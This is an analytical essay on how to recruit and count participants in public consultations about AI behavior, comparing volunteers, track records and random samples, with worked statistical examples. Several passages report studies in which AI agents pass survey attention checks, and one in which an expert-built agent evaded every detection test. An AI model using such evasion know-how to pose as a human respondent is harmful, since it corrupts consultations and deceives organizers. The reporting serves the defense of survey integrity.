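One round came close to putting the same questions to two groups recruited in different ways. According to *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, the Collective Intelligence Project developed the round with the organizers of the industry-wide forum to ask how far people trust AI agents to act for them. If any questions had the same wording in the round and in the forum's initial survey, the organizers could compare the online participants' answers with the forum participants' answers, country by country. Answers the forum's participants gave after deliberating would not be a fair comparison, because by then they had spent hours learning about the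 subject.

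## Track records, volunteers and random samples compared for AI consultations

A consultation on AI behavior involves three jobs. Some people propose statements, such as "A chatbot should give a patient survival odds when asked." Others rate the statements, and the organizer then decides how to count the ratings. The same method need not suit all three:

| | Proposing | Rating | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
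| Representativeness | Matters least, since others still vote | Random sample | Equal votes, adjusted for who refused |
| Quality | Volunteers with records | Records help only where answers can be checked | Dropping people who didn't read |
| Fake or organized participation | Records and a cap per person | Random invitations by mail | No rule is safe once a group is large enough |
| Cost | Volunteers | Volunteers | Little difference |
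| Sustained effort | Volunteers | Volunteers | Little difference |
| Legitimacy | Open to everyone | Random sample | Equal votes |

These are judgments more than measurements, because organizers have hardly ever put the same questions to groups recruited in different ways.

### Proposing statements

The people who propose statements don't have to resemble the public, because a good statement needs only one author. Suppose 1% of people would think of a particular rule. A random panel of 40 has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of them. It also leaves out nearly everyone with unusual experience, such as nurses who have watched patients consult chatbots. An open call can reach many more of these people.

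People with no track record can still write usable rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that a model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's constitution. The result is reassuring, but a bias test can't show whether the principles were wise.

Paid participants might use chatbots to write their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants from the survey website Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons. Chatbot answers would ruin a survey of opinions, but they do less harm to a call for proposals, because a rule drafted by a chatbot can still be good if real people then vote on it. The bigger danger is that one person with an AI model could submit thousands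 of statements and crowd out everyone else's. An organizer therefore needs to cap proposals per verified person.

### The case for track records

People whose influence depends on their track record have a reason to read statements before rating them. They also learn the task with practice. Someone who has rated 50 statements has seen how a rule about privacy can conflict with one about preventing harm, while a first-time participant may notice only one side. Requiring a track record also means that anyone running a fake account has to do a good deal of work before it has any influence.

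Track records are also arguably fairer than a lottery, because anyone willing to put in the work can earn one, whereas a lottery excludes nearly everyone who wants to take part. In *Beyond Community Notes*, Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compare the programs at X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube. They recommend a larger and more diverse set of contributors but warn that maintaining quality will be the challenge.

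Researchers who recruit online already rely on track records. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of people with high approval ratings for earlier survey work. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably didn't write. At Amazon Mechanical Turk, the thirteenth company, the figure was around 16% of 400 responses. If the researchers required high approval ratings there too, the ratings did not keep fake respondents out. Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, and outsiders can't check its detection tool.

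An independent test also found large differences between suppliers. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested 12 checks for AI agents on 211 people they surveyed in person. They kept the five checks that people rarely failed but many AI agents did. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6.0% on Prolific (a difference that could be chance) and 41.0% on a service that uses Mechanical Turk. Where an organizer recruits may therefore matter more than whether it asks for a good record.

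### Why past outcomes are a poor test on questions of value

Alimohammadi and colleagues object that scoring people by agreement treats consensus as a proxy for truth and disagreement as a sign of low credibility. Their argument is about content moderation, but it is stronger for a consultation on values. A rater who approves a note about old bombing footage can turn out to be wrong, because the date of the footage can be checked. But someone who wants chatbots to give blunt survival odds is not mistaken just because most participants prefer a gentler answer, and her disagreement with them does not show how carefully she thought.

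A pass mark based on past results would still count against participants with minority views. Suppose 40% of a pool want blunt chatbots and lose votes on related questions. If 90% of the majority but only half of this minority meet the pass mark, the minority's share of the counted votes falls from 40% to 27%. Participants who understood the rule would also have a reason to hide their views, whether or not raters on Community Notes have done so.

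A defender of track records could reply that the test could check something other than past results, such as whether people pay attention, understand the question or can predict what others think. These checks all have right answers, but some work better than others.

**Attention.** A question such as "select 'disagree' here" catches bored people without asking about their values, but it no longer catches machines. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, built a web survey and had agents take it 600 times, using three open models small enough to run on a single computer. The agents passed the attention checks on the survey's text and image pages every time.

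Checking how people answer detects AI responses better than testing whether they can answer. The best test in the study by Zhang and colleagues looked for signs such as typing that was too fast or too regular. It flagged none of the in-person group and every commercial agent that had only basic instructions. But in a consultation about AI, such a filter may exclude people who are unusually comfortable with AI. The average rating of how ethical it is to use AI to fill in surveys was much higher among responses that failed the tests (2.47, against 1.04). Removing those responses corrects the result if machines wrote them, but some may have come from people who pasted in a chatbot's answer.

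*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of how survey respondents use language models, notes that the models answer comprehension questions arguably better than people do, so a comprehension test may not detect their use. A hard test would also exclude more people who have little education or are answering in a second language, whose views the consultation may most need. It makes more sense to explain the question again after a wrong answer, and to exclude only people who are plainly not reading.

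An organizer could ask participants what share of the public supports a rule and score their guesses against a random sample's answers. This is fairer to dissenters than scoring them on whether their own views match the outcome, because a person who wants blunt chatbots and correctly guesses that only 30% of the public agrees with her gets full marks. But people base such guesses partly on their own views, so those with rare opinions would probably make larger errors on average. Knowing what others want also doesn't seem a good reason to give someone more say over the rule. The skill seems more useful for choosing people to draft compromises.

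### Counting the same rule in different groups

An invented example shows how much the choice of group can matter. Suppose 10% of the public follow AI closely, and 30% of these engaged people back a proposed rule. Among everyone else, 58% do. True support is then 55%:

0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 58% = 55.2%

The organizer asks for volunteers, and 80% of those who come forward are engaged. The organizer then applies a track-record test. 90% of the engaged volunteers pass it, compared with 60% of the others, who have had less practice.

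| Who answers | Share who are engaged | Support for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whole public | 10% | 55% |
| Volunteers | 80% | 36% |
| Volunteers who pass the record test | 86% | 34% |
| Random sample of 1,000, if everyone answers | About 10% | 55%, within about 3 points |

Nearly all the error comes from volunteering, which adds 19 points. The record test adds only about two, because in this example it doesn't select people directly by their opinions. It can't correct for the people who never joined, and it makes the pool slightly less like the public.

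Bridging doesn't necessarily help either. If engagement is unrelated to the line of disagreement the model has learned, the rule's bridging score falls along with its raw support. Under the earlier simplifications, the score would be 0.31 for the whole public, 0.14 for the volunteers and 0.12 for those who pass the test.

If the model had separated engaged people from the rest, the score would be 0.18 for the public and 0.19 for the volunteers, so the mix of participants would hardly matter. But the score would then measure how far the two groups agree, not how many people want the rule. Bridging gives the engaged tenth of the public roughly as much say as the other nine-tenths.

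Weighting can correct the gap under favorable conditions. If the organizer asks volunteers how closely they follow AI and knows that less engaged people make up 90% of the population, it can give the 20% of volunteers who are less engaged 90% of the weight. With 1,000 volunteers, the estimate would be right on average, with a margin of error of about six points, the same as for a random sample of 250. This assumes that less engaged volunteers think like less engaged people who didn't volunteer, and a similar assumption failed in the Census Bureau's vaccine survey.

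### A balanced panel against the full pool

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested balancing by training copies of one language model on ratings from different groups. The ratings came from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,394 people from several countries compared chatbot answers. Using the LEXIMIN lottery, they drew a group of 145 of these raters that matched US adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education. They then compared the trained models with the constitution that the US public wrote for Collective Constitutional AI.

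OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on that constitution and ranked the models' answers. The model trained on the panel of 145 beat the one trained on the whole pool 61.8% of the time, although it learned from only a tenth as many comparisons.

Several details complicate this apparently strong support for representative panels. Only 56 of the 145 panelists were in the United States, yet the panel's model also beat one trained on 230 raters whom PRISM had selected to represent the country. If resemblance to the US public explained the results, the model trained on the PRISM raters should have done at least as well.

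The researchers also trained a model on everyone's ratings, weighting each person by their chance of being on the panel. Mathematically, this gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels that the lottery could draw. This model beat the one trained on the unweighted pool only 52.0% of the time. Demographic balance may not explain all of this small lead, because the weighted version also stopped people who had made many comparisons from counting more than others with the same weight.

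The single panel's much larger lead may therefore be partly due to which people the lottery happened to pick. It may also come from repetition, because every model trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model went through its data about 20 times and the full pool's model only twice. When the researchers shortened the panel's training to allow for this, the ranking stayed the same. A model trained on data from 145 people drawn without quotas would help to separate these explanations, but the main comparison's five models don't include one.

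The experiment is good evidence that a small panel can supply enough ratings to train a model. It is weaker evidence for balancing. It also doesn't compare volunteers with a true random sample, because all the panelists had already joined PRISM.

### Where random sampling falls short

The 55% support in the invented example assumes that everyone invited answers. If 20% of engaged people answer a random invitation but only 4% of others do, engaged people make up 36% of the sample and support falls to 48%. The majority disappears once engaged people are 3.6 times as likely as others to answer. The random sample is still far better than the volunteer pool, which engaged people were 36 times as likely as others to join, but random selection doesn't guarantee the right answer.

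Random selection also does not make answers thoughtful. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge different AI policies. A person asked about chatbots and survival odds may never have considered the question. Deliberation helps, but paying 1,000 people the $500 that each member received in Snohomish County would cost $500,000 before any other expenses. Most organizers can afford either quick opinions from a large sample or considered opinions from a small panel, and an estimate from 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

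Small random panels often leave out small minorities. A group that makes up 1% of the population has a 67% chance of getting no seats on a random panel of 40. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten of its members, too few to estimate what the group thinks. An organizer can invite extra members of the group and reduce their weight in the overall count, or hold a separate panel for them. Either way, the organizer needs to know beforehand which minorities the rule affects.

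Volunteers may also lie about themselves to get a seat. The Ash Center's *Mini-Public Selection* (2023) lists resistance to manipulation, fairness and transparency among the goals that designers of selection lotteries can pursue. In the earlier example with 17 volunteers, a young graduate who claimed to be an older person without a degree would raise her chance of selection from 8% to 32%. An organizer can check ages against identity documents, but education is harder to verify and political leaning nearly impossible.

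Online panels also have fake members. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an AI agent with full knowledge of their tests, and the tests never caught it. They consider such agents an unlikely threat because each run cost $6.23 and the survey paid $1. That reasoning works for people who take surveys for the money, but a company or campaign that wanted to defeat the invented rule could fill 100 of the 1,000 places for about $623 in running costs, which would push support just below 50%. It would still have to learn the tests and get 100 accounts past the platform's identity checks. Taking over 100 invitations sent by mail would be much harder.

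Most members of a random panel serve once and leave just as they have become good at the task. Some leave earlier, and *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose substitutes for members who drop out of citizens' assemblies. A draft paper, *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025), nonetheless prefers short-term juries, warning that randomly selected bodies could become as polarized and corrupt as elected legislatures.

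New samples are also useful when opinions change. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the experiments in collective decision-making that OpenAI funded had problems with frequent shifts in public opinion and with bias in who took part. An organizer that updates its rules every few months could draw a new sample each time.

AI representatives might let a random sample answer many more questions, but Anthis and colleagues found that people revised their policy views less when an agent spoke for them than when they joined the discussion themselves. In the experiments with simulated people, agents based on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than those based on four other companies' models, so a consultation on how AI should behave would need to consider the choice of model.

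An organizer has to choose a population before drawing a sample. An AI company has a complete list of its users and can sample them cheaply, but that list can miss people its systems affect, such as a rejected job applicant who has never used them. A government would naturally sample its residents. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community decisions about AI to draw on everyone those decisions affect. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang go further and call for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

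The choice of population can decide the result. If 70% of Americans but 40% of everyone else supported a rule, it would pass in a US sample and fail in a global one, with about 41% support. Statistical methods can't determine which population is right. Using volunteers doesn't avoid the question, because a volunteer pool is also taken to represent some population, and the organizer often hasn't said which.

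### Mixed designs

An organizer can combine the methods by giving different jobs to different people. YouTube already does this with its version of Community Notes. Lloyd and colleagues report that volunteers write the notes and the company pays other people to rate them. They also suggest replacing the algorithm with randomly selected juries of users.

**Anyone may propose a rule, but only randomly selected people vote on it.** Similar ideas exist for legislation. *Juries, not referenda* (Threlkeld, 2015) argues that random juries should have the final say on laws because referendums are poorly suited to informed decisions and favor the wealthy. In the 2025 draft paper on juries, elected legislators would propose bills and large random juries would choose among them.

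This combination uses volunteers for their ideas without letting them decide which ideas win. The main difficulty is the number of proposals. If 1,000 people cast 34 votes each on 1,000 statements, every statement gets 34 votes and a margin of error of about 17 points. To reduce that margin, the organizer could spend half the votes on a first round, keep the 50 best statements and spend the rest on those. Each finalist would then get 340 votes and a margin of about five points, although some good statements would be eliminated by chance in the first round.

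A shortlist also suits bridging, because every participant can rate every item. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the Community Notes algorithm wrongly held back only 1.3% of helpful notes when every rater rated every note. In larger simulations with rating patterns closer to the real program's, it held back more than 40%. The simulations also differ in other ways, but an organizer who can ask everyone to rate all 50 finalists has little reason to accept ratings as incomplete as those in Community Notes.

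**Track records could affect how many proposals people can make, but never their votes.** Everyone gets a small number of proposals, and people whose earlier ones were clear and not duplicates get more. X's quota for AI writers is similar. If the record depended on how many votes a person's proposals won, people with unpopular ideas would gradually lose the chance to propose them, so the organizer should score things it can check and never take away the basic allowance. It should also verify who owns each account. With those limits, records would deter spam and reward effort while keeping every vote equal. This seems the best use for them in a consultation on values.

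**A random panel can veto volunteers' choices.** Volunteers draft and select proposals, and a panel from the wider public approves or rejects the result. X's random check has the same basic form, except that it draws only on contributors. Suppose 70% of engaged people want a rule but only 40% of the others do. The rule would get 64% support in the volunteer pool from the earlier example, but only 43% among the public. A random panel of 40 that needed a majority to approve the rule would block it about 85% of the time, and a panel of 200 would block it about 98% of the time.

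But like X's check, a veto can't restore a proposal that volunteers have already rejected. The rule with 55% public support won only 36% among the volunteers, so the panel would never see it. The organizer could fix this by letting the panel review rejected proposals of its choice and by showing it a random selection of them, so that the panel doesn't depend on the volunteers to point them out.
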